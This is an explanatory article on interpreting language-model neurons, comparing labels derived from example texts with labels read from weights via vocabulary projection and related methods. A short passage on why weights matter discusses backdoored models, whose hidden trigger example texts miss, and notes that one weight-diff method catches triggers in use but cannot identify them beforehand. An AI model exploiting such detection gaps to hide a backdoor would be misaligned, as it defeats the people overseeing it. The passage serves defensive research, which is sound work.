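# Explaining neurons in language models without prompts or example texts

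## What a neuron is, and where text enters an explanation of it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Many of its parameters belong to small units called neurons. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside these networks, and some of them try to work out what individual neurons do. The usual method is to collect texts that activate a neuron strongly and ask another language model what those texts have in common. The alternative is to examine the neuron's weights, which are numbers set during training that determine what the neuron responds to and what it contributes to the network. How much the weights alone can explain is an open question. The answer depends partly on how "data-free" is defined, because some methods that their inventors call data-free use text at some stage.

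### From tokens to neurons

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that appears often in this literature, has 256,000 tokens on its list. The embedding matrix holds one vector for each token on the list, and the model looks up the vector for each token of the input. These vectors are the initial values of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every later layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix to get one score for each token on the list, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

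Between these two ends, attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers. Attention carries information from one position to another, so the vector at the word "it" can pick up information about the noun several words back. Each attention head computes how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, then adds a mix of information from those positions, weighted by relevance. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It contains thousands of hidden units, called neurons, with 9,216 per layer in Gemma-2-2B.

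A plain neuron has two weight vectors, both as long as the residual stream. The input weights decide how strongly the neuron fires:

activation = s(in · x)

Here x is the residual stream at that position, after a rescaling step. The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and summing the results, which gives a large number when the vectors point in similar directions. The function s is the activation function, in the simplest case ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through a small example. One neuron receives the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and has weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Another neuron in the same layer has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.0, so its activation is zero.

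The model then multiplies the neuron's output weights by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. When researchers say a neuron "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it, they mean this dot product and this addition.

A plain neuron outputs little or nothing when its sum is negative. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports an example from a model whose training pushed most weights to zero. The neuron's sum peaks at +3.5 to +3.9, mostly on speech verbs such as *whispered* and *announced*, and falls as low as −7.2, mostly on *is* and *are*. Its activation function is GELU, a smoothed ReLU, which maps −7 to practically zero, so the neuron adds practically nothing at those low points. "Speech verbs" is therefore a reasonable first description of when the neuron matters.

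### Gated neurons and their signs

Most current models have a more complicated neuron. A gated neuron has two vectors on the input side, the gate vector and the in vector, and multiplies what they yield:

activation = s(gate · x) × (in · x)

A common variant is SwiGLU, which *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) traces through the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families. In SwiGLU, s is the SiLU function (also known as Swish), SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). This is nearly z when z is large and positive, and nearly zero when z is large and negative. In between, it dips to a minimum of about −0.28.

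Suppose gate · x = 2 and in · x = −1.5. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 1.76 × −1.5 = −2.64, and the model adds −2.64 times the output vector to the residual stream. If adding the output vector raises the score of the token *until*, the neuron lowers that score in this context. If in · x were +1.5 with the same gate value, the activation would be about +2.64 and the neuron would raise the score. So the gate mostly determines whether the neuron does anything, and the in vector determines whether it adds or subtracts the output vector.

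The SiLU function dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so a negative gate value can reverse the sign of the activation. With gate · x = −1, SiLU gives about −0.27, and an in · x of −1.5 produces a small positive activation, +0.40. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, found a neuron late in the model OLMo-7B for which rounding such values to zero would be a mistake. It normally removes the direction for *again* from the stream, but where *again* is a plausible next word, a weakly negative gate reverses the sign and the neuron reinforces that direction.

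A gated neuron can therefore need two descriptions. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) analyzes a clear example in detail, neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it (the version of Gemma-2-2B that Google trained to follow instructions). Its activation reaches +2.76 on program code full of comparisons and minus signs, where it promotes words like *negative* and *positive*. On the phrase "it wasn't until 1817", its activation reaches −4.53 and it promotes *wasn't*, *until* and *wait*. Anyone who looked only at the texts with the highest activations would conclude that the neuron responds to polarity and miss the stronger of its two responses. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva chose this neuron as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is. In the handful of OLMo neurons that Gerstner and Schütze studied closely, one sign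 often gave far larger activations than the other and was also easier to interpret.

Across 12 gated models, Gerstner and Schütze found that the gate and in vectors of most neurons are nearly perpendicular. If the gate vector points east and the in vector points north, a strong positive activation requires x to lie in the north-east quarter of the plane, whereas a plain neuron with a single input vector activates across half the plane. The sign of the activation is a convention, since reversing both the in vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's effect unchanged. "Positive" therefore means little until someone has looked at the output vector.

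### Neurons that mix concepts

Two descriptions may still be too few, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) treats this as the basic objection to using the neuron as the unit of explanation. However, Wes Gurnee and coauthors, whose work Feucht and Bau summarise, found single neurons in middle layers that track one property of the context, such as whether the text is Python code. They also found early-layer neurons that respond to an assortment of rare multi-word strings.

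The standard explanation for this is superposition. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so it has room for only 2,304 directions at exact right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs many more concepts than that. But the same space has room for vastly more directions at *nearly* right angles, and they interfere little if only a few concepts are present at once. On this account, a concept corresponds to a direction, which researchers call a feature, and there is no reason for features to line up with neurons. A neuron whose input weights overlap with the directions for, say, horse riding and school timetables will fire on both.

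The dominant tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Training an SAE requires activations collected by running the model on a great deal of text. An explanation of a neuron's weights in terms of SAE features therefore depends on that text, even if nobody consults it when writing the explanation.

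### Where the text comes in

Explaining a neuron involves gathering evidence about it, describing it in words, and checking the description. Text can be used at each stage, independently of the others.

Text enters at every step of the procedure that most later work builds on. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied this procedure to the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. They ran GPT-2 XL on texts and recorded where each neuron fired strongly. They then gave GPT-4 excerpts containing those strong activations, and it generated a short explanation of the neuron. To test the explanation, they gave it to GPT-4 with a text, and GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation on each token. They scored the explanation by how well these predictions matched the true activations.

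Avrahamy and colleagues' method, ROTATE, uses a neuron's weight vector and the unembedding matrix to split the vector into several directions, each tied to a small group of tokens. This step uses no text, so they are right to call it data-free. To describe each direction, however, they give a language model both the direction's top 50 tokens and example texts from a 2-million-token sample of the Pile, a large public text collection. To check the description, they have a language model write 40 sentences that fit it and 40 that don't, run the model under study on all 80, and compare the neuron's activations. Their scores show that the directions are useful, but they are weaker evidence that a neuron can be labeled without text, because the model that wrote the labels was also given example texts.

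Text is hardest to avoid when checking an explanation. Feldhus and Kopf sort the tests in use into five families: predicting activations from a description, feeding in inputs that should or shouldn't trigger the neuron, intervening on the neuron and watching the output, comparing descriptions with one another for similarity of meaning, and asking people. Tests that predict or compare activations need text, and watching the output requires running the model. A label can still be said to come from the weights if it is checked only after it is final. If the score helps to choose the label, the label depends partly on text. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, for example, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) generate several candidate descriptions per neuron and score them against activations, so the check helps determine the wording.

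The word "prompt" is confusing here because two language models are usually involved. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* calls the model under study the subject model and the one that turns evidence about a neuron into words the explainer model. Instructions to the explainer are prompts in the everyday sense, but they provide no evidence of how the subject behaves on text. In an extreme case, the explainer receives a very long prompt and the subject receives none. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, passes on and tries for himself a result of this kind, that strong language models can interpret a machine learning model's weights when given them as a written-out list of numbers. His demonstration does not concern the neurons of a language model. The opposite case is MAIA, an agent that Bau Lab describes, in which the explainer proposes inputs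 for the subject, looks at the activations and designs the next experiment.

Example-based labelling describes a neuron from texts in a collection on which it fires strongly, as Bills and colleagues did. Prompt-based labelling describes it from what happens when someone runs the subject model on chosen, random or generated prompts, as MAIA does with its own inputs. This includes stock prompts unrelated to the neuron, because the subject model still has to process them. Weights-only labelling describes a neuron from the model's parameters, without running the model on any text. By these definitions, ROTATE's splitting step is weights-only, but the descriptions tested in the ROTATE paper use both weights and examples.

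Weights-only labelling still relies on words. A common method, vocabulary projection, multiplies a weight vector by the unembedding matrix and takes the top-scoring tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An explainer can then label *donkey*, *mule* and *horse* as animals that people ride because of what it learned from its own training text. But the approach uses no observations of the subject model running.

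### Reasons to do without text

Cost was an obvious early motive for avoiding example texts. OpenAI, in its summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, called the procedure "quite compute intensive". That argument is much weaker now. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, put the cost of explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features from example texts at $1,300 with Llama 3.1 as the explainer or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against about $200,000 for earlier methods. Choi and colleagues trained an explainer with only 8 billion parameters and released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Working from the weights also takes compute. Avrahamy and colleagues report that splitting the neurons of one layer took about 3.8 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, for Gemma-2-2B-it and 6.7 hours for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, not including the time needed to write descriptions.

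A better reason to do without example texts is the bias that comes with any collection of them. Labs have explained neurons and features with WebText, C4, the Pile, RedPajama and logs of chatbot conversations, among others, and they can only see what a neuron does on the texts in the collection they use. Feldhus and Kopf make the general point that descriptions cannot cover a wider range than the data behind them. The forum post *weight diff svd for llm monitoring* gives the example of an SAE that is built for a chat model but trained on the kind of text used for its base model. Such an SAE has trouble finding features for refusing a request, presumably because ordinary web text contains few refusals.

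For most models, only the developer has the training data, which is arguably the right collection of texts to use. *Watch the Weights* (2025) starts from the problem that companies that release the weights of powerful models often withhold the full training data, while methods based on activations often need, or assume, data that resembles it.

Example-based labelling also misses behaviour that no collected text triggers. The standard example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Unless the collection includes the trigger, a neuron that takes part in the backdoor will get a label for whatever else it does. OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness in its own method, whose explanations describe a correlation between text and activation and so could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Watch the Weights* instead extracts the main directions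 in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights. The forum post on the same method claims near-perfect detection of backdoors in use. This detection compares those directions with the model's activations as it runs, so it can catch a trigger when someone uses it, but it does not identify the trigger from the weights beforehand.

In principle, the weights should contain the answer. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, observes that a network's weights and architecture fully specify what it does on every possible input, including inputs that nobody has thought of. A single neuron's weights specify its response to every possible x, but not which x it will receive from the rest of the network.

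## Labelling neurons from example texts and prompts

Running the model on text shows which inputs a neuron receives. Labels made this way are the benchmark for explanations derived from the weights, but they were less accurate in later tests than their scores suggest. Most are made with variations on the procedure that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023.

### OpenAI's pipeline

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the OpenAI team gathered its evidence. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data and, for each neuron, picked the five with the highest activations. GPT-4, the explainer, received these as a list with one token per line and the neuron's activation next to it, rescaled to a 0–10 range.

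A second GPT-4 instance, the simulator, predicted activations from the resulting description. For each token, it assigned a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the average of those numbers, weighted by probability, was the predicted activation. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations:

score = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)² )

Here a is the true activation on a token, p is the predicted one, ā and p̄ are their averages, and the sums run over all tokens in the scoring texts. A score of 1 means the predictions increase exactly linearly with the true activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

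The score penalises a label for being too broad only when the scoring texts include a case where the label wrongly predicts activation. EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that fires on *stop* only after *don't* or *won't*. Suppose the text is *stop here don't stop now*, with one token per word, and the true activations are 0, 0, 0, 9, 0. A correct label might lead to the predictions 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, which score 1 because correlation ignores overall size. The label "the word *stop*" is too broad and might lead to 6, 0, 0, 6, 0, which scores 0.61. But if the text contained *stop* only after *don't*, both labels would lead to the same predictions and score 1.

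Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) report in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that OpenAI scored each label on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Half were top excerpts because most neurons fire rarely, so a handful of random texts may contain almost no activity to predict.

The OpenAI team also devised a more demanding test called ablation scoring, which Bau Lab summarises. They replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL is running and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. They divide this change by the change from fixing the neuron at its average activation, and subtract the ratio from 1. A perfect simulation scores 1 because it leaves the output unchanged, and one no better than the average scores 0. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly relied on correlation,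 which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

OpenAI acknowledged that the "vast majority" of its explanations scored poorly, and Choi and colleagues cite an average score of 0.151 from the paper. OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the model's neurons. OpenAI judged most of these well-explained neurons not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger subject models.

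Some of the difficulty comes from choosing neurons as the units to explain. In layer 10, neurons had an average explanation score of 0.147. The team then searched the same layer for directions that GPT-4 could explain, alternately writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to fit it. Bau Lab reports that those directions averaged 0.718. That figure is inflated because the search optimised the score, but the gap is too large to blame the neurons' low scores on GPT-4's ability to describe things.

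### Choosing among many candidates

An explainer's first attempt is often poor, and another attempt takes little compute, so Choi and colleagues, at the interpretability lab Transluce, designed their method for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make several. They searched a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text for each neuron's strongest activations. Because the model has gated neurons, they kept separate sets of examples for the most positive and most negative activations. For one neuron, the negative examples mention places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound, while the positive ones mention the eastern Sierra and beers from the East Coast.

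The explainer, GPT-4o-mini, sees 10 to 20 examples and writes a candidate description. It repeats this many times with different selections of examples. A simulator then scores each candidate on 25 held-out texts, 20 that strongly activate the neuron and five chosen at random, and the highest-scoring candidate becomes the label. The candidates for neuron 8883 in layer 31 varied widely. One described "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" and scored 0.01. Another described tokens with particular capital letters and scored 0.28. A third listed word fragments such as *ab*, *stab* and *LAB* and scored 0.86. A single attempt could easily have produced the first description, which sounds plausible but is almost useless for predicting the neuron's activations.

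Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict activations directly, because scoring so many candidates with a very large simulator would have been too expensive. They trained it first on randomly chosen candidates and then on those that its first version had ranked highest. They also trained GPT-4o-mini on the best of 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, so that its later descriptions would resemble earlier successful ones. This is a form of distillation, in which a model learns to produce in one step what previously took a longer procedure. With this trained explainer and 25 candidates per label, the whole process cost about 4.6 cents per neuron.

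For comparison, one member of the team labelled 100 random neurons by hand. This person saw the same examples and could revise a description after seeing its score. On fresh texts, the human labels averaged 0.55 and the automated ones 0.61. With a different simulator, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without fine-tuning, the same labels averaged 0.34 and 0.38. The automated labels still scored higher, but changing the simulator cut their score by more than a third. Scores from different simulators are therefore not comparable, and the rise from OpenAI's 0.151 to 0.61 overstates the improvement in the labels. The subject model and the texts also differed between the two studies. Choi and colleagues also caution that a fine-tuned simulator may learn links between wording and activation that mean nothing to a human reader.

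### How the explainer's instructions change the label

Lee and colleagues kept the neurons and example texts the same and changed only the format in which the explainer received the texts. OpenAI's format puts an activation value after every token, which makes the text long and hard to read. The simplest alternative, Summary, shows the plain excerpt followed by a list of the tokens with high activations. Highlight puts those tokens in square brackets within the text. HS does both, and AVHS also gives the activation values of those tokens.

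| Format | Tokens per prompt | Score, GPT-3.5 | Score, GPT-4 | Human rating, GPT-3.5 | Human rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,338 | 0.172 | 0.175 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Summary | 959 | 0.212 | 0.174 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.189 | 0.174 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| HS | 1,032 | 0.207 | 0.168 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| AVHS | 1,360 | 0.197 | 0.172 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

Five of the paper's authors rated the labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which format had produced each one. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, every new format beat the original, and Summary did best although it gives the explainer less information. With GPT-4, the differences were not statistically significant.

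Individual labels can change a lot between prompts, which these averages don't show. The web page for *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* gives the example of neuron 818 in layer 36, with GPT-3.5 as the explainer. With the original format, GPT-3.5 produced the label "words related to financial markets and economic conditions", which human raters scored 1.4. With Summary, it produced a label about prepositions, specifically *to*, which they scored 4.8. With AVHS, the label was about phrases describing causes and connections between events. The neuron and its activations were the same each time. A reader who saw only the first label couldn't tell that it described the subject matter of the excerpts rather than what the neuron responded to.

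A stronger explainer seems to reduce this sensitivity but doesn't always remove it. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini also wrote better labels from highlighted text than from OpenAI's list of tokens and values. Asking it to reason step by step first made its labels worse, which they attribute to less variety among the candidate labels.

### Separating several meanings

Choosing the best of many candidate labels still leaves only one label for each sign of a neuron's activation, and a polysemantic neuron may need more. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) try to produce a separate label for each meaning and then improve the labels one at a time.

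Their system first has GPT-4o write broad descriptions of a neuron's top examples, keeping every plausible pattern. GPT-4o then splits these descriptions into single conditions, such as "this neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". An embedding model converts the conditions into vectors, placing similar conditions close together, and a clustering algorithm groups them. The system takes the most central condition from each group as a starting label. In up to five rounds, GPT-4o receives the earlier versions of the label with their scores and proposes eight revisions, and the system keeps the one whose predictions best match the neuron's activations.

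Liu and colleagues tested this on the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Revision raised the average score in every layer tested, by about 0.05 in Llama and 0.06 to 0.10 in the other two models. In layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, it rose from 0.517 to 0.619. Most of the gain came within the first five rounds. The only scored comparison is with the same system without the revision step, so it is evidence for revising labels against activations but doesn't test whether splitting them helps.

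NeuronScope found about five meanings per neuron in Llama and between two and three in the other models. These counts are probably too high, because the clustering compares the wording of descriptions rather than the texts that activate the neuron. One Llama neuron has six labels, three of which concern the symbol # or the start of a comment in program code. None of the six covers words like *calculate* and *compute*, which were the first condition in the initial descriptions. For another neuron, a label made with Choi and colleagues' approach lists American college towns such as Corvallis, Rolla and Stillwater. NeuronScope replaces it with three labels that look like one idea at three levels of breadth: the token *Rolla*, towns known for notable institutions or events, and any populated place in the world.

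### One neuron in different text collections

All these methods depend on the collection of texts that supplies the examples. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that a single collection can be misleading. BERT, an older language model from Google, turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. The "neurons" in this study are those 768 coordinates in the final layer, not the hidden units of an MLP layer.

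The researchers ran BERT on four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of sentences from Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. Among the Quora questions, coordinate 221 responded most strongly to those asking what a song means. In one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences began with dates and reported events, including an air battle in 1940 and plans for a football stadium. Its top sentences from the novels described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who saw only one of these lists would have confidently given the coordinate a clear label.

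To see how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for shared patterns in groups of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups of top sentences for coordinates and in 14% of the groups of randomly selected sentences. The average coordinate showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The top sentences for random directions in the vector space showed patterns in 82% of the groups, about the same as for coordinates. A coherent list of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a particular coordinate stands for a concept, since a random direction will usually produce one too.

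Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, so the sentences farthest along a direction tend to be neighbours and share a theme. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so its farthest sentences come from a different neighbourhood than those of another collection. Some patterns also came from the annotators themselves, as some annotators found far more than others.

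Some coordinates did have a meaning that held across collections. The researchers tested whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily as a coordinate's activation increased. Within a single collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of the coordinate-word pairs tested. It was true in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than expected by chance. These figures for BERT may not apply to MLP neurons, which are better candidates for meaningful units than random directions because each neuron passes through its own activation function. It is still useful to draw example texts from several collections, as Choi and colleagues do to some extent by mixing chat and web text. A neuron that never fires in the chosen collection gets no useful label.

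### Testing labels on new sentences

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's highest-scoring labels. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and treated each label as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the label covers and on nothing else.

A label can be wrong because the neuron doesn't fire on some text that fits it, or because the neuron also fires on text that doesn't fit. The researchers built a set of sentences to test for each error. To test for the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence around each one, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired. To test for the second, they searched a large collection of text for tokens where the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each token fit the label. The researchers checked the resulting sentences by hand and removed invalid and ambiguous ones.

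Even for these top-scoring labels, the neuron fired on only 64% of the words that fit the label (precision of 0.64), and the label covered only half of the neuron's firings (recall of 0.50). The harmonic mean of the two, the F1 score, was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. Among the top-scoring labels, the original scores from OpenAI's simulator barely correlated with accuracy on the new test (0.1), partly because those scores all lay between 0.8 and 1.

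One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on *Wednesday* in "every Wednesday evening", but it also fired on *Google* and *Facebook* when they followed the word *on*. The days it missed did not follow *on*. The label described the most common case of a pattern that depended on the preceding word. Other neurons fired on the opposites of their labels, such as *above* for a label about *below*. Most of the missed activations involved a coherent concept unrelated to the label, as expected of polysemantic neurons.

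Labels with these errors could still get high simulation scores because five of the ten scoring texts were top excerpts and only five were random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on *2000* and a label that also covers *2001*. The five top excerpts all contain *2000*, so the label predicts the neuron's activations on them perfectly. Only a random excerpt containing *2001* could expose the mistake. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Choi and colleagues also score their candidates with five random texts, so their selection can miss much the same errors.

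The labels are also often vague. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or just the ingredients of a pizza. They suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English.

SASC (Summarize and Score), a method that Bau Lab describes, also uses generated text to produce labels. It runs short phrases from a text collection through the subject model and has a helper model summarise the ones that activate a unit most. The helper then writes new text that fits the summary. The score is the difference between the unit's average activation on this text and on unrelated text, measured in standard deviations. In a test on artificial units with known functions, SASC identified 88% of them. However, the score measures only whether text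 that fits the summary activates the unit, so it could be high even if the unit responds equally to three other subjects. Detecting those responses takes something like Huang and colleagues' search for other activations.

### Testing labels by changing activations

A neuron may fire on years without the model using it to reason about years. To test for this, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between two runs of GPT-2 XL. They illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year in a form the model relies on, replacing its activation on this prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

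They ran such tests for several common concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and names, with two tasks for each and sets of neurons of increasing size. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random, though labels about numbers did better than chance. Neurons chosen directly by how well their activations tracked the relevant words did better still, so neurons with causal effects existed, but the labels mostly failed to identify them. Even then, changing the answer took hundreds of neurons together, and they found no task where changing one was enough.

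That last result limits what the test can show about any single label. If a concept is spread across hundreds of neurons, an accurate description of one of them will also fail the test, because the others still carry the original value. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using labels to decide which neurons to edit than against using them to describe what activates a neuron. It was also run on GPT-2 XL, and Huang and colleagues caution against extending their results to newer architectures.

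### Why top examples say little about moderate activations

OpenAI's explainer labelled each neuron from five excerpts out of 60,000. The label reflects the neuron's behaviour on the other excerpts only if that behaviour resembles what the neuron does on those five.

A neuron's strongest activations often make it look simpler than it is. Suppose its input weights have an overlap of 0.8 with one concept's direction and 0.3 with each of two others. When present at a strength of 10, the first concept produces a sum of 8 and each of the others produces 3. The top examples will all involve the first concept, so a label based on them will be accurate for the peaks. Activations around 3 can come from either of the other concepts or from weak instances of the first. The label misses most of this range, and a score based mainly on top examples won't reflect this. Moderate activations are also far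 more frequent than peaks, so together they can matter as much to the model's output.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a paper on vision models, suggests that top examples may work better for sparse autoencoder features, which are less likely than neurons to mix concepts. Choi and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their own neuron labels. They sometimes found that a behaviour depended on neurons activating well below the range they had described. In trials of their interface for exploring Llama, some neurons with labels about the Bible were active on unrelated inputs.

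## Reading a neuron's weights as lists of tokens

Each weight vector in Gemma-2-2B is a row of 2,304 numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Vocabulary projection converts such a vector into scores for tokens:

z = wU

Here w is the weight vector and U is the unembedding matrix, which has one column per token. Each score in z is the dot product of w with one token's column. Sorting the tokens by score gives a list that a person or an explainer model can label.

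### From output weights to token scores

The projection makes most sense for output weights, because the model itself multiplies the residual stream by U to score possible next tokens. The stream is a running sum, and a neuron with activation a adds a·w to it. If we ignore the normalisation step before U and any reaction by later layers, the new scores are

(x + a·w)U = xU + a·z

The neuron therefore changes each token's score by a times its entry in z, whatever else the stream x contains. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities. If one token's score rises by 1 relative to another's, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of about 2.7. A positive activation promotes the tokens at the top of the list and suppresses those at the bottom. A gated neuron's activation can also be negative, which does the reverse, so both ends of its list matter.

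Suppose a model has a three-dimensional residual stream and five tokens, and one of its neurons has output weights (1, −0.5, 0). The column for *mule* is (2, 0, 1), so its score is 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 2. The table also shows what happens when a neuron activation of 1 changes the stream from (1, 1, 1) to (2, 0.5, 1).

| Token | Column of U | z | Score before | Score after | Score after, with normalisation |
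|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *mule* | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.78 |
| *horse* | (2, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.40 |
| *of* | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| *the* | (0, 1, 1) | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| *Monday* | (−1, 2, 0) | −2 | 1 | −1 | −0.76 |

From the z column alone, a reader would probably label this neuron "animals that people ride", and might add that it suppresses *Monday*.

The last column includes the final normalisation, here RMSNorm, which many recent models use. RMSNorm divides the stream by the square root of the average of its squared entries. The neuron's contribution raises this divisor from 1 to 1.32, so *mule* gains 0.78 instead of 2, and *of* loses 0.24 although its entry in z is zero. In this example, the changes still rank the tokens in the same order as z. A real stream is a sum of contributions from thousands of neurons, so a single neuron usually changes the divisor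 much less than it does here.

The older LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average of the vector's entries. Both kinds multiply each coordinate by a learned number called the gain. The subtraction and the gain are the same for every input, so researchers can apply them to the weight vector before projecting it, as *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) does. The divisor depends on the whole stream, so researchers can't calculate it from one neuron's weights. But it is the same for all tokens, so leaving it out changes the size of the scores and not their order.

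### Where the method came from

People first used the projection on activations. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist described the "logit lens", which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model. (Logits are the scores before they are converted into probabilities.) The lens gives a list of likely next tokens after each layer, as if the model ended there.

Geva, Schuster, Berant and Levy shifted from studying activations to studying weights in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021). They treated each neuron as a memory entry, whose input weights are a key that matches certain contexts and whose output weights are the value the layer returns when the key matches. According to Oh and colleagues, the tokens that a value projects to agree with the contexts that trigger its key far more often than by chance. Beating chance is easy here,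 because a random token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands would almost never agree.

A second paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), focused on output weights. As Avrahamy and colleagues summarise it, the paper treats these weights as updates to the residual stream, each of which raises the probability of a small set of tokens with related meanings. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva, Gupta and Berant) then extended the approach to a transformer's other weights, including those of attention.

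The projection later became a step in automatic labelling. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) applies the model's final normalisation to the vector, projects it, and gives GPT-4o mini the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens to describe. Apart from the explainer's work, this takes one matrix multiplication and no example texts. In the paper's comparison, these labels were better than labels from example texts at predicting a unit's effect on the output, but usually worse at predicting what activates it.

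In one of their examples, a unit's top tokens are *war*, *War*, *wars*, the Spanish and Italian word *guerra*, and a form of the Russian word for war. The texts that activate it are about bidding and competition, because it promotes *war* in phrases like *bidding war* and *trade war*. "War" is a good label for the tokens the unit promotes, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know which texts activate the unit.

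### Projecting the input weights

One can find out what activates a neuron by taking the dot product of its input weights with each token's vector in the embedding matrix. The dot product measures how strongly that vector pushes the neuron towards firing. For a gated neuron, this gives two lists of tokens, one for the gate vector and one for the in vector. Researchers usually multiply the gain from the normalisation before the MLP layer into the input weights first.

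This comparison is most exact in the first layer, where the stream consists of the current token's embedding, whatever the first attention layer has added and, in GPT-2, a vector for the token's position. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found many neurons in the first two layers that fire almost exactly when the current token is one particular word or word fragment. They identified these neurons by running the models on text, but an input list should also reveal this sort of behaviour. The exact token matters even here. A word like *on* can be four different tokens, depending on capitalisation and whether a space comes before it, and Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to only some of the four.

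The same study found neurons in early layers that respond to a token's position in the text, and neurons in layers 4 to 6 that respond to the *previous* token, such as a comma. Attention has to move information about the previous token to the current position, and it transforms the vectors it moves. A neuron that responds to a previous comma therefore needn't have input weights that resemble the comma's embedding, so its input list could look like noise even though its behaviour is simple.

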